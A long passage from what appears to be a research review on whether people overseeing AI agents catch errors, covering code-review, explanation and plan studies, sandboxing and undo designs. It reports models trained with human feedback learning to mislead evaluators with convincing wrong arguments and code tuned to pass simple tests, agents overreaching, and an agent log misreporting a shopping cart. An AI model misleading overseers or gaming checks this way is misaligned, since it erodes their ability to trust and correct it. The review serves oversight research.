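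Yan's results raise the separate problem of who decides what counts as harm. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both actions as overreach because the assigned tasks required neither. But some participants may have welcomed the phone call, in which case approving it was not a mistake. Excluding the call lowers the share of overreaching actions that participants approved from 40% to 32%.

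### Ordinary vulnerabilities in code

A developer reviewing a code change usually has more time than one answering an approval prompt, and can see the whole change on the screen. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who read all or nearly all of an agent's code with care, 61% often let some kind of action through without checking it closely. Catch rates for commands are therefore weak evidence of catch rates for code, which researchers have measured separately, mostly before coding agents existed.

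In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review about 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. Most participants worked as software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an algorithm that specialists have long considered broken.

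The researchers asked everyone to take the task seriously and to assume that the code passed its tests. One group got no further instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security problems, and gave two of those groups different checklists. One checklist had 22 items, including two that pointed to the planted flaws. The other had seven, all relevant to the change.

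| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Review it for security, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Review it for security, with the 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

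Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who were asked to focus on security as eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Reviewers without the instruction had 66 chances to find a vulnerability, two per person, and succeeded in 8 (12%). The other three groups succeeded in 127 of 234 (54%). In probability terms, the instruction made detection about four and a half times as likely, which is still a very large effect for a request that takes almost no effort to make.

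The reviewers' own explanations fit this. Among those who had no security instruction and missed the logged password, the most common explanation was that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure or readability of the code. Some assumed that a separate security review would follow. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners which issues they focused on when reviewing code, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said that they always considered it. Those who had not mentioned it earlier may consider it less often than they think.

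Adding a checklist to the instruction produced no measurable improvement, even when every item applied to the code. A few reviewers ignored the list or read it only after they had finished. Others lacked the knowledge to act on it, including one who had judged MD5 to be a good choice. The groups were small enough that the study could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points, so checklists may still help, but much less than the instruction did.

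Telling overseers of AI agents to think about security might help, but these participants got the instruction only once, just before a single review. Reviewers might stop noticing an instruction that appears above every pull request, as people do with permission prompts. The researchers also measured detection but not false alarms, so some of the gain may have come from reviewers who became suspicious of everything. Even among participants looking for security problems, more than half missed a password written to a log.

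Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants code that failed to check user input. For 80 of them, the missing check allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. For the other 66, the program accepted a number without checking that it was in a sensible range. Although both flaws had the same cause, 52 of the 80 (65%) found the SQL injection flaw, which appears in many textbooks, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the less familiar one.

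The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the textbook flaw, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unfamiliar flaw did. The other 60 never found the flaw, although they knew there was one and had fewer than 150 lines to search. Eight of those who missed the unfamiliar flaw had settled on an unrelated bug, which the researchers had planted to check that people were making an effort. A warning mainly helps reviewers who would recognise the problem if they thought to look for it.

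Matthew Finifter's Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review a web application for security vulnerabilities. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and no reviewer found them all. Some reviewers did far better than others, but neither experience nor education predicted which ones. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report problems.

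### Looking at code is not looking at effects

These miss rates are a reason not to rely on unaided inspection, whether one favors judging stated reasoning or concrete effects. In several of the experiments, people who looked at what the agent would do, or at the code itself, still missed most of the harm. An advocate of judging effects might take this as support, but the reviewers had to work out the effects in their heads, and many seem to have failed at that step or never attempted it.

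These comparisons also don't show how explanations affect reviewers, because none compared reviewers who were given the agent's reasons with reviewers who weren't. An explanation might have directed reviewers to the right line, as the security instruction did, or it might have reassured people who were already inclined to approve. In the browser game, the details that revealed three of the threats appeared only in the agent's history log, just above the prompt. Players missed those threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that ran untrusted code or sent data out. Players often failed to use relevant facts that were on the screen, which would be a problem for both written explanations and written reports of effects.

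Some harms are also hard to find even by reading the code closely. A few of the practitioners Braz and Bacchelli surveyed thought code review was the wrong stage for catching certain vulnerabilities, because they appear only when the program runs. Others had trouble seeing how distant parts of a program would interact. Similarly, players of the game split almost evenly over a command that displays a personal settings file. Both answers were defensible, because only some developers keep passwords in that file.

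The two flaws in the website code show that observing effects could help much more with some flaws than with others. Someone who triggered the database error and opened the log would have seen a readable password, and would have recognized the problem without security training. Only 1 of 33 reviewers found that flaw by reading the code without a security instruction. But running the program would not have exposed the weak algorithm, MD5, to a reviewer who did not already know that it was broken, because it turns a password into a string of meaningless characters, as a sound algorithm would.

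## Experiments on explanations, plans and reasoning traces

To measure how an agent's account of its work affects reviewers, researchers have to change the account while keeping the work the same. Most have done this with questions that have a known answer, using an AI that gets about half of them wrong. They count how often people accept the right answers and how often they accept the wrong ones. A good explanation widens the gap between the two rates. If an explanation raises both rates equally, people are accepting more answers without getting better at telling right from wrong.

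### A food order, a flowchart and a checklist

Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, is an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Its trace consists of a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find the agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

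In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once. It had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could watch, edit the plan or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 at the aquarium task.

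Only one pizza order went wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log recorded that three items had been added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI displays the browser beside the trace, so the participant could have checked the cart there.

The aquarium errors were different. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right total. Looking at the result would not have helped much, because a total based on a guessed price looks like any other total. The overseer had to check the trace to find out where the price came from.

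People who noticed a problem did not always act on it. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behavior, and point out that people may rely on a system just to save time. That seems to describe this participant, even if he or she called it trust.

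The traces were long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's process. Another was a short written answer with links to the evidence for each claim. The last was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. All three opened annotated screenshots when clicked, and the full trace stayed available. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. Each saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

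| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time, wrong answers | Average time, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Cited evidence | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 34 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s | 8 min 12 s |

The checklist did best on both kinds of answer, but this is a shaky ranking. Each display had its own three tasks, so a display that happened to get the easier errors would look better. The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. (Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers decided before the analysis for which tasks that was a correct reply.)

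People also spent about a third longer with the checklist than with either the flowchart or the cited evidence, including time spent thinking aloud. They went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited evidence. Some found the checklist confusing because it was separated from the order of events. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the extra looking this confusion caused, and the researchers suggest testing whether that kind of separation makes people think harder.

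The reasons people wrote for their wrong judgments are more informative than the ranking. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One of them wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". Four accepted an error because the display offered evidence, whether or not it was conclusive.

Looking at the process helped one participant catch an error, by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had a child. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like that. It is much worse at revealing that the agent took the right step but misread the page, because the box in the flowchart looks the same whether or not the agent read the page correctly.

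The table compares three ways of arranging an account that came largely from the agent, so it doesn't show that judging effects is better than judging stated reasoning. The checklist was the display most concerned with the outcome, but the researchers filled it in from the agent's trace. Where the agent had failed to meet a requirement but its trace recorded success, the checklist showed the requirement as met. A checklist made this way for the food order would have had a tick next to "three items in the cart".

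In the third, better-controlled study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

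When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, but not because participants caught more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in each condition. The difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that participants rejected with the ordinary trace.

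The new display did change how confident people were. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new display. People who accepted a right answer rated theirs at 5.0 with the ordinary trace and 4.7 with the new display. Low confidence was therefore a somewhat useful sign of a wrong answer with the ordinary trace, but not with the new display. The researchers suspect this was due to the green check marks, some of which showed requirements as met when the agent had not met them.

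These estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. For time saved on errors that people found, g was 0.65, with an interval that includes zero. For the rise in confidence when people missed an error, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which would have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday use.

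### Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

Much larger experiments exist for simpler tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that many papers had reported better human decisions when an AI explained its advice, but had used an AI far more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement, even though using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

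They therefore chose questions that the AI and an average person answered about equally well. The 1,626 users in their studies judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the answer or, for the logic questions, argued for it in a sentence or two.

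For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Better writing didn't prevent this on the logic questions, where the explanations were adapted from a test preparation book or written by one of the researchers.

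On book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI get something obvious wrong and started to discount its advice. Explanations seem to do less harm when people can judge the case without them.

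That work predates chatbots, whose explanations are longer and more fluent than highlighted words. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta answered half correctly. Its responses used text from real chatbots and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw every combination.

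Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati also tested reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave high school graduates problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam, so that few participants could work out the answers themselves. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose chain of thought is visible. Each display was tested with 25 people. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's published accuracy rates.

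| Study and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With an explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues, answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| With an argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| With the full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| With a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
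| With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(Theta's wrong answers fared better than its right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

In both studies, as in Bansal and colleagues' study, people accepted both right and wrong answers more often when an explanation supported the answer. The increase was larger for right answers, so these explanations did carry some information. Whether they help overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that an AI is right 90 times in 100 and that people react as they did to Theta. Adding an explanation would lead people to accept about ten more right answers and about 0.5 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile if the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when an agent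 proposes deleting a backup, the explanation does net harm.

An explanation also made people less inclined to look further. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, and people's confidence in their final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people judged answers with the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, whether they saw full reasoning traces or arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% when they saw the answer alone. This does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the arguments were the only display that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of a trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while readers of both arguments rejected more wrong answers, which an overseer would usually prefer. With about 100 wrong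 answers per display, however, the gap between 55% and 47% amounts to roughly eight judgments.

Summaries of the reasoning made little difference in either direction. This matters because, as Palod and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary and hide the original text.

### Plans that look right

Agents also explain themselves before they act, by writing a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a trip. GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models, wrote the plans. The researchers rated three plans sound and three flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

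Among participants who saw the plans exactly as the agent wrote them, 81% to 97% trusted each sound plan and 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one, so an observer could infer almost nothing from their approval about which kind of plan they had read.

He and colleagues expected that people who could edit a plan would read it more critically, like a programmer looking for a bug. About half of the participants could edit, and their trust was no better placed than that of the others. Their edits improved one flawed plan slightly but made all three sound plans worse on average. Taking part in the planning also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in the plans.

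But "flawed" meant different things in different tasks. In one, the user wanted to buy euros and to sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always dropped one of them unless somebody split the step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a person who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing.

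The researchers considered the credit card plan flawed too, yet the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without intervention. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent got the right result only 6% of the time without intervention, because it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The researchers counted trust in the credit card plan as misplaced and trust in the Japan plan as well placed, though a user who cared about the results would have scored them the other way round.

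Participants judged the execution correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the plans. When they could approve or change each action on the Japan trip, the success rate clearly improved, to about 23%, but most people still ended up with the wrong itinerary. Although they had both the request and the proposed itinerary, most either didn't compare them or missed the mismatch.

These figures measure what people believed. Participants who could not edit a plan could not reject it either, so the study doesn't show how many would have stopped the agent if they had been responsible for the outcome. It does suggest that a tidy, numbered plan covering every part of the request looks trustworthy, and language models can write one even when the agent can't carry it out.

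### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human ratings teaches real models to win approval for bad work, a question the theory of persuasion had left open. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts the ratings. Nobody instructed the models in this study to deceive anyone.

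In one task, a small model answered questions about a long passage and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers trained it in two ways, once with ratings collected for this task and once with general ratings from a popular chatbot comparison site. To judge each answer, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes and could consult the passage. Training barely improved the model's performance on the task, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the task-specific ratings and from 47% to 70% with the general ratings.

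The model defended wrong answers more convincingly after training. Before training, it sometimes contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence, and people noticed. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

The other task was programming, and its result suggests that looking at effects isn't always enough. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. They accepted 30% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 48% afterwards, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the way people check code. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote, so the effects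 the students saw were real but unrepresentative of how the programs behaved overall.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often, which indicates that the cause was what the training rewarded. Both models had only about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the time limits were tight, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for the agents of late 2026. The experiment did show that ordinary training can lead models to mislead people without anyone intending it.

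People might learn to resist an assistant's arguments if they found out each time that they had been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had five conversations with an assistant built on GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each one. The assistant argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes wrong. Overseers of agents seldom get feedback that quickly.

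Current models are persuasive when persuasion is the goal. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that people acted on what they heard, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers.

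This is still indirect evidence about approving an agent's work. A person who changes their mind about a policy or gives money to a charity hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so the study measures how far people moved, not how many errors they let through. Those systems were also trying to persuade, whereas most agents write their summaries while doing another task. And an overseer can often check the work by opening the file or looking in the cart, while no one can look up the correct opinion on a tax. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that experience or wariness will let people see through a well-written justification.

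### Explanations that help people find errors

Defenders of stated reasoning can fairly reply to much of this that most of the explanations in these experiments argued for the AI's answer, and such arguments unsurprisingly make people accept it. An explanation could instead show the overseer where the work might be wrong, by giving its sources, stating its assumptions or making its contradictions easy to see.

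The evidence best supports giving people sources. When Theta was wrong, people who got links and no explanation accepted its answer 68% of the time, compared with 78% for people who got the answer alone. Those given links also accepted more of its right answers. The researchers varied the links experimentally, so the links probably caused the difference. The account of explanations as a way to make checking easier also predicts this result.

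All the links led to real pages, most of them accurate. Links to fake or irrelevant pages would not have the same benefit. Only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit, bringing acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%. People therefore caught the most errors when they had links without an explanation.

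People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Even with the disproof in the same paragraph, people caught only 30% of these wrong answers. Training can also remove contradictions, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment it made the arguments more consistent.

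The evidence for listing assumptions is mostly that people liked the lists. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, half of the participants praised them, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, which made a fairer comparison, a display that included assumptions didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Part of the difficulty is that an agent can only list the assumptions it recognises, and the agent that uninstalled chartkit probably didn't recognise the one it made. Two participants seem to have sensed this problem, because they became suspicious of short or empty lists.

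A display can also include arguments against the AI's own answer. Palod and colleagues' figures give some support to this approach. Bansal and colleagues tried a version in which the AI highlighted evidence for the alternative whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because doubting an answer doesn't reveal the right one. This is less of a problem for an overseer. Participants who rejected the AI's view of a beer review had to supply a better one, but an overseer who doubts an agent's command can refuse it and ask a question, and the delay often does little harm.

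Participants in the second trace study also asked to be told what the agent had failed to find. One ranked the checklist first because it showed this, and complained that the other two displays conveyed unjustified confidence. An agent's admission of failure, like an admission of bad intent, gives an overseer more information than a claim of success. In the aquarium task, the line "child's price not found, estimated instead" would have shown all six participants what only three noticed. They would still have had to look up the price, and the three who did notice never got the total right.

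## Experiments and methods that let reviewers check effects

A reviewer who reads a command or a code change has to work out its effects mentally, and many of the reviewers in the earlier experiments did this badly or not at all. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether showing people the effects improves their judgement.

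### Seventeen programmers and a live display

In live programming, the editor runs the code continuously and shows the values each line produces next to that line. Ferdowsi and colleagues added an AI assistant to such an editor and recruited 17 people, 15 of them students. Eight used the live display. The other nine could also run the code, but had to press a button and add a print command for each intermediate value they wanted to see. The experiment therefore compared easy and laborious ways of inspecting effects, and nobody had to rely on reading the code alone.

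Participants had ten minutes for each of two programming tasks and could choose among five AI-written suggestions per task. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, if several pairs tied, return the one that came first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. The other task was to compute statistics from a table about dogs with some missing values, and two of the five suggestions were correct. The researchers counted a judgement as successful if the participant submitted a correct program, or ran out of time while fixing an error they had correctly identified.

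On each task, three of nine people failed without the live display and none of eight failed with it. The three who failed the letter-pair task submitted a wrong program and didn't notice, and the three who failed the dog table task ran out of time before they had worked out which suggestions were right. If the display made no difference and three of the 17 people were going to fail anyway, all three would land in the same group about 21% of the time (p = .206), so the result could easily be chance.

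One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Counting people instead of failures, five of nine failed in one group and none of eight in the other. This comparison looks stronger, and chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 3% of the time. But it combines accepting a wrong program with running out of time, and it's easy to find a favourable comparison after seeing the results.

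The session recordings give some idea of why the display might help. On the letter-pair task, five of the eight people who had it found the error by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person who didn't have it. On the dog table, people with the display spent about 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others. They also found the task less demanding and much less frustrating. The display didn't make people significantly faster on either task, and it didn't make the letter-pair task feel easier.

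### A comment about ties

One participant who got the letter-pair task wrong gave "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason for choosing a suggestion. The suggestion opened with a comment stating that it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code below the comment did not do so. This invented function has the same fault:

```python
def most_common_pair(text):
    # Ties go to the pair that comes first alphabetically.
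    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i + 2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

The loop counts each pair of letters, and the last line returns the pair with the highest count. When two pairs tie, Python's `max` returns whichever appeared first in the text, not whichever comes first alphabetically.

| Input | Counts | Function returns | Correct answer |
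|---|---|---|---|
| `tatag` | ta 2, at 1, ag 1 | ta | ta |
| `agtagt` | ag 2, gt 2, ta 1 | ag | ag |
| `tagtag` | ta 2, ag 2, gt 1 | ta | ag |

Running the function on `tagtag` exposes the error, because `ag` comes before `ta` in the alphabet. The first input contains no tie, so it can't expose the error. The second contains a tie, but the function gets the right answer by luck.

Seeing an effect helps reviewers only if they know what the effect should have been. The participant who relied on the comment had run the code. The researchers' text contained a tie, but it was hard to see at a glance which pair was the most common, so the wrong answer looked as plausible as the right one. Another participant made the same mistake after running the code, and a third never ran it.

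Intermediate values make this easier. With `agtagt` the final answer looks fine, but the counts show that `ag` and `gt` tie at 2, and a reader who remembers the tie rule will want to know how the program chose between them. The comment can also help if the reader treats it as a claim to test. It states the rule the code is supposed to follow, and the reader can invent an input that the rule applies to in about a minute.

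Later studies add some indirect evidence. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, a 2025 study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, people who repeatedly inspected and tested the AI's changes understood the code better, though people who already understood it better may have been more inclined to check. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked whether business users could find flaws in an AI's data analysis from explanations in ordinary language. The researchers encouraged them to distrust the AI, and concluded that forms other than prose might support more reliable judgements. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) notes that spreadsheet users can judge the output directly, but nobody can observe what a change across many files does without reading or running it. Ferdowsi and colleagues tested only small, self-contained programs, so their result may not apply to an agent's typical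 work.

### Seeing effects before they are final

An agent that deletes files or sends messages changes things outside the program on the screen. An overseer has several ways to see those effects in time, and the chartkit example shows what each would have revealed.

The simplest method is a dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do and then stops. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, point out that Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on many servers, already offer dry runs. They want more services to do so, and to show users the state that an agent's action would produce. Showing that state would extend existing dry runs, which they describe as a way to predict whether a request will succeed. The command to uninstall chartkit was certain to succeed, but the developer needed to see which folder it would delete. Even an accurate preview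 can go out of date if someone changes the files before the real command runs.

A sandbox lets the action run for real, but on a copy:

1. The overseer's tool copies the relevant files into a container, an isolated environment with its own file system.
2. It blocks network connections that the task does not need.
3. The agent's command runs inside the container.
4. The tool compares the files before and after, and shows the overseer the differences.

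A sandbox can't show harm to anything that is missing from the copy. If the developer had copied only the reporting program and its packages, the comparison would have listed the deleted chartkit folder but wouldn't have shown that the deletion breaks the invoicing script. To see that harm, the developer would have had to copy and run the other teams' programs too. Large copies take a lot of computing resources. When Patil and colleagues' system tests a database command, it has the language model write a miniature version of the database instead. The test then depends on what the model includes, so it relies on the same sort of judgement the overseer was trying to check.

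Staged changes happen in the real system but stay provisional. Most databases support this through transactions. Suppose an agent has to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for five years. It runs the deletion inside a transaction, and the database reports that 48,000 accounts are gone. The overseer expected about 500, so she rolls back the transaction, which restores all of the accounts. If the number had looked right, she could have inspected a few of the deleted accounts and then committed the change, making it permanent. However, other users may have to wait while she decides. A pull request is also a staged change, but only to the code.

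Records of the files and network connections that an action touched are useful in any of these settings. Programs must go through the operating system to open a file or contact another computer, so it can log these requests without the agent's help. For chartkit, the log would have shown deletions under `/usr/local`, well outside the project. These logs can be very long, since one routine installation can touch thousands of files. A display that put everything outside the project folder at the top would probably be more useful than a complete list. Network logs show where data went and how much was sent, but encryption usually hides the content.

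An overseer can review a sandbox log before the AI takes the real action. By the time they can read a log of the real action, they can only respond to a problem by undoing it.

### Checking afterwards and undoing

Patil and colleagues argue that checking afterwards is often better, because code is hard to understand and people can judge an outcome more easily than the instructions that would produce it. They acknowledge that this does not suit every task, and that for an audit report, checking the process may be better. They present an argument and a working design, but they do not test whether people make fewer mistakes this way.

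The argument depends on being able to undo actions that turn out badly. Patil and colleagues' system can do this by saving the old state and restoring it, using transactions for databases and the version-control program Git for files. It can also run a second action that reverses the first, which uses fewer resources but is less reliable. Reversing a Slack message, for example, takes more than a "delete message" command, because the system has to know how many messages to delete. If nobody has supplied a reversal, the language model writes one, and the system records whether it worked. The researchers describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, which may be acceptable for a chat message but not for the only copy of a backup.

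Git can't track files outside the folder where it was set up, so the system restricts agents to that folder. For chartkit, this restriction would have mattered more than the ability to undo changes, because an agent confined to the project could not have deleted the shared package.

Some effects can't be undone. An email can't be recalled after a short grace period. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't retrieve data that someone has already downloaded. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing, but a colleague may have already read the message and acted on it. Whether a payment can be reversed may depend on the bank or the recipient.

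For actions like these, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the damage in advance. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to the bank account. Their own implementation was crude. It searched the user's request for the name of a service and released that service's login details, so a request that mentioned the bank only to say "leave it alone" would presumably have released the bank login.

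Actions also become harder to undo over time. If an agent corrupts a shop's database on Monday and someone notices on Friday, restoring Monday's copy also erases four days of orders. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive after other work has built on them. Checking afterwards therefore works best for effects that show up quickly.

### Patches that pass the tests

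Automated tests let an overseer check some effects without watching anything run. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, examined how informative a pass is, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a patch, which a grader then checks with two fixed sets of tests. One set checks that the problem is fixed, and the other that whatever worked before still works.

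METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches to three software projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests, and METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of those.

That figure already allows for the maintainers' strictness. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches win approval 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Because the maintainers reviewed only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't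 include this uncertainty.

The maintainers refused many of the passing patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which no test of effects was meant to detect, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing patches are harmful. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and had to judge mainly by reading, so some of their verdicts may be wrong. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and current models may do better.

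But the maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, either because they didn't solve the problem or because they broke other parts of the project. In an invented example, an online shop's website crashes when a product has no price. The agent traces the crash to a function that turns text into numbers, and changes it to return 0 when the text is blank. The new test loads the page for a product without a price, and it passes. The old tests also pass, because none of them gave that function blank text.

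The shop's stock system uses the same function. Suppliers sometimes send lists with blank quantities. The function used to raise an error on these, and the stock system skipped the line. Now the function reads each blank as 0, so the stock system marks the product as sold out. The tests measured real effects accurately, but none of them covered the stock system. A maintainer who knew that other parts of the shop relied on the error might have spotted the problem from the diff.

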